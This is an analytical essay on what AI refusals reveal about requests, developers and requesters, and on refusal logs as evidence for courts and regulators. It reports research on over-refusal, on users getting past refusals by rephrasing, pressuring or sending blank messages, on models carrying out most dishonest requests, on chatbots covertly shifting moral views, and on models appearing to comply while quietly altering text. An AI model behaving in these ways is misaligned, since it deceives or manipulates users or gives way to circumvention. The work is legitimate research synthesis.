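Noise in refusals can also mislead an observer. Scale Labs studied how models respond to security teams defending computer networks. When the researchers deleted phrases such as "this is a sanctioned training environment" from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Saying the work was authorised, which ought to make a request look more proper, made refusal more likely. There is reason to distrust such statements, since anyone can type them, but an auditor who saw only the refusals would be worse informed as a result.

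Some refusals are good evidence of something other than a problem with the request. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, found that the models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about countries that permit it. A refusal was therefore evidence of how the government being criticised treats its critics, but it gave no reason to think that criticising that government was improper.

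The models' explanations didn't help, because some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of why it refused does not reliably explain its behaviour. The *Blind Refusal* results are compatible with this, because a model's discussion of an unfair rule can be good evidence about the rule even if it doesn't accurately explain what caused the refusal. Older models often gave no reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, so an observer learned only that the model had refused.

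### What a refusal reveals about the developer

The auditor may care less about this one contract than about which companies she can trust with the next one. Refusals are evidence about the companies too, because developers shape how their models refuse. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that model size did not explain how often models refused politally sensitive requests. One of the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was the most inclined to refuse outright, and the paper attributed the differences to the developers' safety methods. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a newsletter summary by the study's authors, describes each model as having a fairly consistent character across the requests.

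A system's consistent character may still be a pose, because a developer that only wants to look responsible will want its system to refuse to make final rulings, just as a developer committed to leaving those rulings to people will. The standard account of how observers can tell the two developers apart comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer who can't observe a worker's ability before hiring might learn about it from her education.

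In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* but the more productive ones only *y*/2, because they find it easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even though education doesn't make them more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

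Refusing may cost two developers the same amount but benefit one more than the other. Suppose that refusing a class of contracts costs a company 10 in lost business. To a committed developer, keeping the limit is worth 15, so refusing leaves it 5 better off. An uncommitted developer gains only 6, in reputation, so refusing would leave it 4 worse off. Only the committed developer refuses, so observers can tell the two apart. If refusing cost only 4, both would benefit from refusing, and observers would learn nothing. In this example, refusals distinguish the developers whenever the cost is between 6 and 15.

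| Cost of refusing | Committed developer (values the limit at 15) | Uncommitted developer (gains 6 in reputation) | What observers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refuses, net gain 11 | Refuses, net gain 2 | Nothing |
| 10 | Refuses, net gain 5 | Complies, since refusing would lose 4 | Who is committed |

The example simplifies reputation, which depends on what observers believe. If every developer refuses, a refusal no longer impresses anyone, and the uncommitted developer might expect to gain less than 6. Both developers will keep refusing at a cost of 4 only if complying would damage the uncommitted developer's reputation by more than 4.

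A ready replacement can make a refusal more informative about the developer. If the city had nowhere else to go, it might accept the first company's offer to draft the rulings, and the company would lose little. Because another company will take the whole job, the first company can lose the contract by refusing, as happened on a much larger scale in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Such a loss does achieve something, contrary to the replaceability argument, because it makes the refusal hard for an uncommitted company to imitate. A refusal reveals little about the developer's commitment if the developer doesn't bear that loss, as when a refused request passes automatically to another of its models and it keeps the customer.

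A company can also just announce that its systems leave final decisions to people. Economists call this *cheap talk*, communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can be informative, contrary to the common view. In their example, an employer has a demanding job that suits a highly able person and another that suits someone less able. If the applicant, Sally, would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays more, she will always claim high ability, and her claim carries no information.

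A developer's announcement can resemble either case. If it tells the city that its system makes too many mistakes to issue final rulings, the city has some reason to believe it, because neither side gains from a contract that ends in hundreds of successful appeals. If it tells the public that it cares about human accountability, the public has less reason to believe it, because every developer would like to be seen that way. Farrell and Rabin also show that listeners can always rationally ignore cheap talk, in which case speakers have no reason to make it informative. They think this outcome is implausible when the two sides share a language and have little reason to deceive each other. The statements about accountability in a refusal are cheap talk, but turning down the contract costs the developer revenue.

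### Whether a trained refusal can inform anybody

A sceptic may object that an AI system's refusal can't give an observer information because it can't be sincere. On this view, a person who turns down work has weighed it and decided against it, whereas an AI system refuses because a company trained it to.

A refusal can be evidence about a request without being sincere, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of fire because it sounds more often when there is one. The auditor needs to know whether the system refuses improper delegations more often than proper ones, and a trained system can do that as well as an untrained person. Similarly, the worker who gets an education in Spence's model "need not think of himself as signaling". He may study only because it pays, and the employer can still infer his ability from his education. For evidence about the developer, the relevant decision is the company's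 choice to train the system this way and keep losing the contracts.

Training creates two problems for an observer. First, a company can train its system to refuse in the situations that auditors and journalists are likely to test, but to comply in the software it sells to offices. The refusal rates from those tests would then be the wrong numbers to use in Bayes' rule. Second, one decision by the company may produce thousands of refusals. If the first system turns down a hundred benefits offices for the same reason, the auditor has mostly seen one policy applied a hundred times, rather than a hundred separate judgments that machine rulings are improper. Each lost contract is still further evidence that the company is willing to lose revenue to keep the policy.

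## Whether refusals change what people think they may delegate

The person most likely to notice a refusal is the one who made the request. In the benefits case, that is the manager who asked for final rulings, saw one system decline and then set up another. She may have learned only that the first system will not issue them, or she may have come to think that no AI system should. Or she may delegate less to AI, for example by giving the next batch of appeals to her officers.

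A refusal can change what a manager knows about the system, what she thinks may be delegated, or how much she delegates, and any of these can change without the others. A manager who has learned only that the first system refuses will send her next request straight to the second, so she will delegate faster than before. Another may decide that people should rule on appeals but keep delegating them because she has no money to hire officers. A third may delegate less just because switching suppliers was a nuisance. A change in one manager's private opinion would also not be enough to create a norm, because norms depend on what people expect others to do and to approve of.

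### What users do after a refusal

AI models choose their words partly at random, so they often answer the same request differently. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. The study used the logs of 15 models to compare conversations in which a model refused with conversations in which the same model answered a nearly identical request, and checked whether the user sent another message. The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of model and dataset. A refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them, and its effect was indistinguishable from zero in the other six.

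The logs don't record whether users who left dropped the idea, did the work themselves or opened another company's chatbot. Those who stayed had mostly not changed their minds. Excluding blank messages, 58% of replies to a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of replies were blank. A blank message makes the model answer again, and in the conversations Kireyev spot-checked, the model frequently went on to produce what it had just refused.

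Some users may have been right to persist, since models also refuse many acceptable requests. The logs come from research platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev used only requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. A manager with a lawful request might take a refusal more seriously. But most reactions visible in the logs fit only the first effect. Users learned that the model had refused and looked for a way around it.

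### Robots that declined and robots that asked

Experiments on whether a machine's reply can change someone's moral views began with robots, before chatbots were common. Two roboticists at the Colorado School of Mines worried about clarifying questions. If someone tells a robot to break a vase and it asks which vase, the robot seems willing to break one, even if its software would later forbid it.

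*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) describes an experiment in which 58 participants watched videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. Participants first rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and most thought it clearly wrong. Half then saw a person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw the person ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos the robot asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the right. When participants rated the act again, those who had watched the robot ask which computer to knock over found it more permissible than before, and their ratings had risen by about one standard deviation more than the other group's (95% interval 0.49 to 1.60).

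The robot may not have caused the change. Jackson and Williams point out that hearing a person make the request so casually, or thinking about knocked-over computers a second time, could have had the same effect. With 29 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so its estimate of the effect's size is rough. It also measured only survey answers.

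In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) showed 80 people a video in which an office worker, alone in the building, decides he deserves a bonus and tells a robot to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible than people who saw the question did. The Bayes factor was 18.7, meaning the results were almost 19 times as likely if the refusal group gave lower ratings as if the two groups did not differ.

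This experiment had no neutral condition and no ratings from before the video, so its results cannot show whether the refusal strengthened the norm or only avoided weakening it. Suppose viewers had rated the theft 10 out of 100 after the refusal and 25 after the question. If people who saw neither video would have rated it 10, then only the question had an effect, by weakening the norm, but if they would have rated it 25, then only the refusal did, by strengthening it. Jackson and Williams therefore claim only that the refusal "reinforced the norm of not stealing, or at least avoided weakening that norm".

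The difference matters when a second system accepts the task. If showing willingness weakens a norm and refusing only avoids weakening it, the second system's acceptance would leave the manager more comfortable with machine rulings than she was before she asked either system. The second system does the whole job, whereas the robot in the 2019 video only asked a question.

The robots also dealt with acts that nearly everyone already condemns. A robot that declines to steal reminds viewers of a rule they hold, but an AI system's refusal to make final rulings may introduce a rule the manager has never considered. More encouragingly for the first system, participants in the 2019 study watched somebody else talk to the robot, and their ratings changed about as much as those of people in an earlier study who had imagined talking to it themselves. If refusals work the same way, one could affect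 managers in other offices who hear about it as much as it affects the manager who received it.

### Chatbots that argue

More recent experiments leave little doubt that an AI system can change people's moral judgments when instructed to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. For half of the acts, participants then discussed the case for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. For the other half, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

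The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for a stricter view if it was below. Among the 26 people who received the stricter arguments and completed the follow-up, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among all 47 people who completed the follow-up, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

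The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for their results. Some of the change may also have come from five minutes of reflection rather than the chatbot's arguments, because the neutral chats gave participants no chance to think about the case. Judgments of how much punishment each offender deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently, so people may change their view of an act without changing what they want done about it.

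In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a longer treatment, in which 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from overall welfare. Immediately afterwards, people who had used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, while those who had used the welfare-based one scored 0.98 higher on welfare-based thinking. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

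A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, the rule-based chatbot raised rule-based thinking by 0.77 standard deviations. Participants also considered 11 policies, such as mandatory vaccination and wider government surveillance. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the shift towards rule-based thinking made people less willing to vote for all of them, although the chatbots had not argued about policy. They used a mediation analysis, which infers how much of an effect happened through an intermediate change and needs stronger assumptions than a direct comparison of the groups. If the estimate is right, a manager who became convinced that people should decide benefit appeals might also become more wary of delegating other official decisions.

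These experiments are only indirect evidence about refusals. Participants in the first study by Lyu and colleagues had an average of about 49 exchanges with their chatbot, whereas the manager read a few sentences. The chatbots argued a case, but a conscientious objector of the kind Anthropic describes only withholds its own work. Participants also lost nothing by changing their minds, while the manager would have to find another way to clear her backlog. Finally, participants heard only one side, but the manager also heard from a second system that treated her request as routine. The results from Hong Kong suggest that a chatbot can make people more lenient as well as stricter.

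*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. A bare "I won't make the final decision" might therefore have some effect too. But the paper attributes the influence to the dilemma, which leaves people looking for an answer, and predicts that users with firm convictions will rely on chatbots less. A refusal may therefore have more effect on a manager who is unsure whether to delegate appeals than on one who has already promised the mayor an automated system.

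### What people already think of machines that decide

A refusal can more easily change what people think they may delegate if they already have doubts about the delegation. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, looked for such doubts in two experiments with 2,658 people. They paid participants a bonus for guessing the other participants' most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of. These beliefs are close to the normative expectations in Bicchieri's account of norms.

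In the first experiment, a representative sample of British adults rated 11 ways of dividing £10 between two people. Some read that one of the two had chosen the division, and others that he had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the divisions, including the equal split, as less appropriate when the model had made them. The equal split's rating was about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, or just under a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. The recipient gets £5 either way, so people seem to object mildly to the delegation itself. When a system declines to rule on benefit appeals, its refusal may draw on a view that many people already hold weakly.

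In the second experiment, American adults rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer when rejection left both sides with nothing. They did not rate rejections by a language model as significantly less appropriate than rejections by a person (p = 0.17). Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people do not object to machines enforcing norms. In their game, however, the model rejected another person's offer on behalf of the person it was working for. When an AI system refuses a task, it refuses the person it is working for, and people may well resent that even if they welcome a machine that enforces norms on their behalf.

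The reason a system gives for refusing could also affect how people receive the refusal. Most people are wary of AI systems that make moral decisions, but *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which participants rated AI more favourably than humans when it only upheld rules that others had already set. Participants thought a machine had no ulterior motives. By this logic, a refusal that cites a law requiring an official to decide should carry more weight than one that presents the system's own opinion. The first system in the benefits case has no such law to cite. The manager may also suspect the company behind the system of ulterior motives, as El Touny did when Copilot refused to summarise her documents.

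### Delegating dishonest work

None of these studies measured whether people delegate less. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) came closer by observing what people asked machines to do. In its first experiments, participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number. About half were honest when they chose example data to train the machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

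Köbis and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people find it easier to ask for dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out. A refusal might have the opposite effect by spelling out what somebody has asked for. Once the first system has said that it will not make final decisions about people's benefits, the manager can no longer send the same request to the second and tell herself that she is only getting help with paperwork. This is a conjecture, because nobody in the experiments received a refusal before choosing what to ask for.

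Another of their results points the other way. When participants could see agents' past reports before choosing one, they preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People who want a task done may use refusals as the participants used those reports, to find out which systems to avoid.

Köbis and colleagues also had people and AI models carry out instructions that participants had written. GPT-4 complied with 93% of fully dishonest requests about the die rolls and people with 42%, though people gave up a possible bonus if they refused. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also carried out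 most of the fully dishonest requests. Newer models have since replaced all of the models tested.

The researchers then tried to make the models refuse more often. They wrote a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. The messages reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The ban at the end of the request worked best, and GPT-4, the oldest model, responded most readily.

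The researchers added the prohibitions after participants had finished writing their instructions, so the results show how the models responded but not whether prohibitions discourage people from delegating dishonest work. More relevantly, 74% of participants in the later experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest that making doing the task oneself the default could reduce dishonest delegation. The first system's offer to draft rulings for officials also reminds the manager that she has an alternative to full delegation, although a second system that accepts everything makes that alternative easy to ignore.

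### An experiment with two systems

A limited search found no study in which a second system completes a task after the first refuses. Existing research makes it likely that requesters learn which system refused, and plausible that some become more doubtful about delegating the task. It provides almost no evidence about whether they delegate less, or whether the second system's acceptance undoes the effect of the refusal. One experiment could test all of these questions.

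Participants would act as managers of a small appeals office. The appeals would come from real people who had done online work, been denied a bonus and asked for a review, so the rulings would affect someone's pay. Each manager could rule on the appeals personally, ask an AI system for drafts or let it make the final rulings. Those who chose the last option would continue, and the researchers would randomly assign them to one of five groups.

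| Group | What the first system does | Who makes the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing until participants have answered the survey | The first system |
| Outage | Reports a technical fault | A second system |
| Refusal | Declines to make final rulings, gives a reason and offers drafts | A second system |
| Objection only | Gives the same reason, then complies | The first system |
| Refusal without replacement | Declines in the same words and offers drafts | The participant |

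The two systems should be the same model under different names, so that the rulings and the waiting time do not depend on which one does the work. The main comparison is between the refusal and outage groups, because participants in both switch systems and then see the second one comply. The baseline group supplies a comparison that the cash-box experiment lacked. If refusal followed by acceptance leaves people more opposed to machine rulings than the baseline group, it has strengthened the norm against them. If it leaves people less opposed than the baseline group but more opposed than the outage group, the refusal has only reduced how much the acceptance weakened the norm.

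To measure the first effect, the researchers would ask participants to predict how the first system, and a system they had never used, would respond to another such request. To measure the second, the researchers would ask them whether an AI system should make final rulings. Participants would also guess, for a bonus, what most others had answered and how many had delegated. These guesses would show whether the refusal changed participants' expectations of others as well as their own opinions.

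Measuring the third effect requires a real decision. Two weeks later, each participant would receive a new batch of appeals and choose again whether to rule on them personally, ask for drafts or delegate them completely. The system offered should have an unfamiliar name. Otherwise, someone who was only avoiding the first system could appear to have turned against delegation.

| View | Prediction for the refusal group |
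|---|---|
| Requesters learn only about the system | They expect the first system to refuse again, but otherwise answer and delegate like the outage group |
| Refusals support a norm | They approve of machine rulings less than the outage group, expect others to disapprove too, and delegate less two weeks later |
| The second system's acceptance cancels the refusal | They match the outage group, while people who met a refusal without a replacement delegate less |
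| The stated reason does the work | They delegate less than the outage group, but no less than the objection-only group |
| Refusals provoke backlash | They delegate more than the outage group |

The fourth prediction would matter most to a developer. If an objection followed by compliance changes people as much as a refusal does, the developer could influence requesters just as much without refusing the work. The third is harder to test cleanly, because people who were refused and had no replacement would also have had practice ruling on appeals, which could itself change how much they delegate. No result would count against the expressive argument, because it does not depend on how requesters react.

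One refusal will probably have a smaller effect than a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. About a fifth of participants in Lyu and colleagues' first study did not complete all three sessions, so recruiting 500 per group, or 2,500 in all, would be sensible.

Even an experiment of that size could miss an effect that builds up over many encounters. A longer version could give participants a new batch of appeals every week and vary the share of available systems that decline, from one in five to four in five. If delegation fell only when most systems declined, a single developer's refusals would have little effect on what requesters do unless other developers' systems also declined.

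## Refusals as evidence for regulators, courts and the public

Suppose a year after the benefits office changed systems, a claimant who lost her appeal takes the office to court. Her lawyer obtains the office's records and finds that one AI system had refused to make final rulings before another made hers. The refusal had no effect on her appeal, but it may now help a judge, a regulator or a journalist work out what the office did and what it knew.

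### From a log entry to a piece of evidence

Somebody first has to record the refusal. The developer's servers may store the request, the reply and a code for the reason, and the office's software may keep a copy. A useful entry would also give the date, the version of the system and any alternative it offered. The developer or the office then sorts the entries into categories and counts them. Outsiders see the results only if the developer publishes them, a court orders disclosure, an employee leaks them, or researchers find the pattern by testing the system. Anyone who does see the results still has to interpret them.

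Even the reason code recorded for a refusal can be misleading. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page. Yet the model refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China and repeated longer pages more than 380 times. If a log recorded this refusal under "length", anyone looking for political refusals would miss it.

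In the claimant's case, the record would show that the office had asked an AI system to make final rulings, a fact the office might otherwise deny. It would also be some evidence that the developer considered such requests improper, if the developer chose the policy and the refusal was not a filter's mistake. The most useful part for the lawyer may be the warning that people should decide benefit appeals, because an official who read it can't easily claim that nobody had raised the problem. But if a programmer had automated the switch to the second system, perhaps no official read the warning.

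The record would not show that machine rulings were illegal, because the company trains its system what to decline, and those limits may differ from the law. It also would not show that the second system decided this claimant's appeal wrongly. The first system's log ends when the requester leaves, so the lawyer would have to match it with the second system's log to prove that the second system completed the same task.

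### Misreading the totals

Totals are easier to misread than single records. Suppose the first developer reports that refusals to make final benefit rulings rose from 400 to 600 a month. A newspaper might conclude that more offices are trying to hand over their decisions. That would be right if requests had risen from 1,000 to 1,500 and the system still refused 40% of them. But if requests stayed at 1,000 and the system began refusing 60%, the increase came entirely from a change in the system.

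A fall in refusals can also mislead. If half the requesters switch to another company's system, the first system receives 500 requests a month and refuses 200. This looks like progress, but offices are still trying to delegate 1,000 rulings a month.

| What happened | Requests to the first system | Share refused | Recorded refusals | Rulings offices try to delegate, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
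| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 1,000 |
| More requests | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 1,500 |
| Stricter system | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 1,000 |
| Half the requesters leave | 500 | 40% | 200 | 1,000 |

When another system will do a task that one system refuses, there is always a risk that requesters will switch to it. A regulator who sees only one company's log cannot tell this switch from a real decline in delegation.

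Publishing the number of requests as well as refusals would distinguish a rise in demand from a rise in the refusal rate, but it would not explain why the rate rose. If a system refuses 80% of improper requests and no proper ones, its refusal rate would rise from 40% to 60% if the improper share of requests rose from half to three quarters, without any change to the system. Repeated attempts also inflate the count. Kireyev found that many users repeat or rephrase a refused request, so 600 refusals may come from far fewer than 600 users.

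### The resignations of 1973 and 2025

Officials have sometimes refused an order that a colleague then carried out. On October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Cox had insisted that the White House obey a court order. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same day.

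Richardson gave his reason in his resignation letter, which the White House released with Nixon's *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973). He wrote that he had promised during his confirmation hearings to protect the special prosecutor's independence, and could not fire him in light of "these firm and repeated commitments".

Less than four weeks later, federal judge Gerhard Gesell (1973) ruled in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal was illegal. He mentioned the two refusals only as part of the history. He based the ruling on a Justice Department regulation that allowed the special prosecutor to be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties", and the government admitted that it had not fired Cox for one. Gesell also held that the commitments Richardson had cited as his reason for refusing had no legal effect. The ruling did not reinstate Cox,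 who had not asked for his job back.

The public reaction achieved more than the ruling. *An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute* describes a "firestorm of public protest" that led to the appointment of a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. The regulation protecting him was almost identical to the old one, but added that the president could not remove him, even for extraordinary improprieties, without a consensus among certain congressional leaders. The refusals probably made the dismissal look worse, since two of the government's most senior lawyers would not carry it out. But nobody can say how much of the protest would have followed if Richardson had obeyed, because the public learned of the refusals and the dismissal at almost the same time, and Cox had defended himself at a press conference that day.

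In February 2025, the Justice Department ordered Danielle Sassoon, who led the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, to drop its corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The dismissal would be "without prejudice", so the department could bring the charges again. Sassoon objected in a letter to the attorney general and offered to resign. She wrote that Adams's lawyers had urged "what amounted to a quid pro quo", in which he would help with immigration enforcement if the department dropped the case. His lawyers denied it. The department accepted her resignation, and several other prosecutors resigned. According to news reports submitted to the court, a senior official gave the remaining prosecutors in the department's anti-corruption section an hour to decide who would file the motion. One agreed, and the department filed it on February 14, two days after Sassoon's letter.

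In *United States of America v. Eric Adams*, Judge Dale Ho (2025) dismissed the case that April with prejudice. This ended the prosecution, as the department wanted, but prevented the government from bringing the same charges again.

The refusers' letters had little to do with that difference. Ho based his main ruling on what the department and Adams had submitted, and set aside the factual material from outside groups, which included the letters. The department's own reasons were enough for him. It argued that the prosecution appeared improper, which Ho considered a reason to end it for good. It also argued that the charges interfered with the mayor's work on federal priorities, but Ho reasoned that the threat of new charges would make the mayor look beholden to the federal government.

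Ho used the letters when he considered whether to reject the dismissal altogether, and even then he assumed, without deciding, that he was allowed to. He cited Sassoon's letter on points such as whether her office had consulted the department before charging a politician. He relied more on other evidence for the alleged bargain, including a letter from Adams's lawyers and the mayor's decision to let immigration officers operate at the Rikers Island jail. He wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain" but made no finding of an explicit one. He also remarked that the lawyers who resigned had apparently understood the implications of the department's position, though his ruling did not depend on that.

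Sassoon's letter also indirectly helped Adams, the defendant she had wanted to prosecute. He complained that its publication had harmed him by revealing that prosecutors planned further charges, and he asked for a dismissal with prejudice on that ground. The department did not oppose his request, and Ho held that it had therefore given up any objection to that outcome. *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025) is also among the documents of a House committee hearing from that March.

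In both cases the refusals drew attention to an act that a court then judged mainly on other grounds. Similarly, the law on who may decide benefit appeals would probably settle the claimant's case, and the refusal would mostly help the lawyer know which records to demand.

An AI system's refusal is also weaker evidence than a prosecutor's. Sassoon knew the case, gave up her job and could have answered questions under oath. The first system had only the information the office gave it, and a court cannot cross-examine it. But its log covers routine requests that would never lead an official to resign, and may be harder to lose than a person's notes. One of Sassoon's colleagues took notes at a meeting with Adams's lawyers, but according to her letter, a senior official had the notes collected at the end.

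### Testing systems from outside

Researchers can study refusals without a developer's logs by repeatedly sending a system the same requests. Dai and colleagues use a tool called AI Watchman to ask several models every two weeks to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Because the requests stay the same, a lasting change in the refusal rate must come from the system. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. On topics that are sensitive in China, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

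The tool also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection.

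The increase on abortion came from only two pages, so chance may have affected it. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page in regular monitoring. A monitor that sends such a page only once would miss the refusal a quarter of the time. It would also miss answers that appear to comply but replace or cut parts of the text. Dai and colleagues found that newer models give such answers more often, and did not count them as refusals. A falling refusal rate may therefore mean that a system complies more, or only that it declines less openly.

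Repeating an encyclopedia page is very different from ruling on a benefit appeal, and AI Watchman's results don't show what real users request. But a regulator could use the same design for delegations by sending each system the same invented appeals every two weeks. Together with the developer's monthly totals, the test results would help explain a rise from 400 refusals to 600. If the system still refused the test appeals at the old rate, the rise probably came from a change in the offices' requests.

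A fixed list of requests can reveal only the refusals that its compilers thought to look for. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids, checks whether it refuses requests about them, and uses the confirmed subjects to look for related ones. In its first test, on a model whose safety training data are public, the program found 30 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse, according to the detailed results (the abstract says 31). Simply asking the model to list them found 28.

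The program was more useful on models whose training data are secret. The company Perplexity had retrained a DeepSeek model to remove Chinese political censorship and found none left on its own fixed test. Rager and colleagues searched a compressed version of the model and still found refusals that matched the Chinese government's positions. A similar search might show that a system refuses to make benefit rulings even if its developer has never said so, but it could not show whether any office had asked for such rulings.

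### What developers have to report

Developers voluntarily publish some information. The documents released with new models often include refusal rates for harmful and harmless test requests, and separate misuse reports describe accounts a company has banned or campaigns it has disrupted. These publications generally don't include monthly counts of real requests refused, by type, which a regulator would need to track delegation.

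According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's narrow definition of these incidents includes deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, deaths or injuries from a loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An ordinary refusal does not qualify, and developers do not have to count refusals in their transparency reports.

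A developer could promise in its safety framework to report refusal statistics, and SB 53 might then require it to keep that promise. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

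The EU AI Act comes closer to covering the benefits case. It classes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits as high-risk. Once the rules apply, these systems will have to record events automatically, and their suppliers and users will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not list refusals among the events to record, though the logs could include them. If the benefits office were in the EU, the logging duty would cover the second system, which makes the rulings, but might not cover the first, because the office never used it for that purpose.

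The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A refusal that changes nothing is not a serious incident. If the second system's rulings violated claimants' rights, they could be one, and investigators might then want to know that another system had refused the task. Neither law requires a company to publish how often its systems refuse.

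### Privacy, chilled use and selective disclosure

A log of refusals records what people wanted to know or do, and many of them had a right to ask. The Texas bill that Dai and colleagues mention allows people to sue anyone who distributes abortion medication by mail. A file of refused questions about medical abortion could therefore interest someone looking for people to sue, even though some of the questions came from patients or students.

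Statistics on refusals can avoid most of the danger to privacy because they don't need names. A developer can publish totals by type of task and withhold very small ones, which might identify a requester if, for example, only one office in a region has tried to delegate appeals. Proving that a particular office received a warning requires its name, but a judge can decide whether the claimant's lawyer should see the record of the warning. A public office has a weaker claim to secrecy about how it decides people's benefits than a patient has about her health, but the claimants' files inside the office's requests still need protection.

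People may also stop asking if they think a refusal will count against them. Many of the requests they give up would be harmless, since AI systems refuse many acceptable ones, as Pattison and colleagues found. Requesters with something to hide would have the strongest reason to move to a system that keeps no logs, so the remaining logs would also be weaker evidence.

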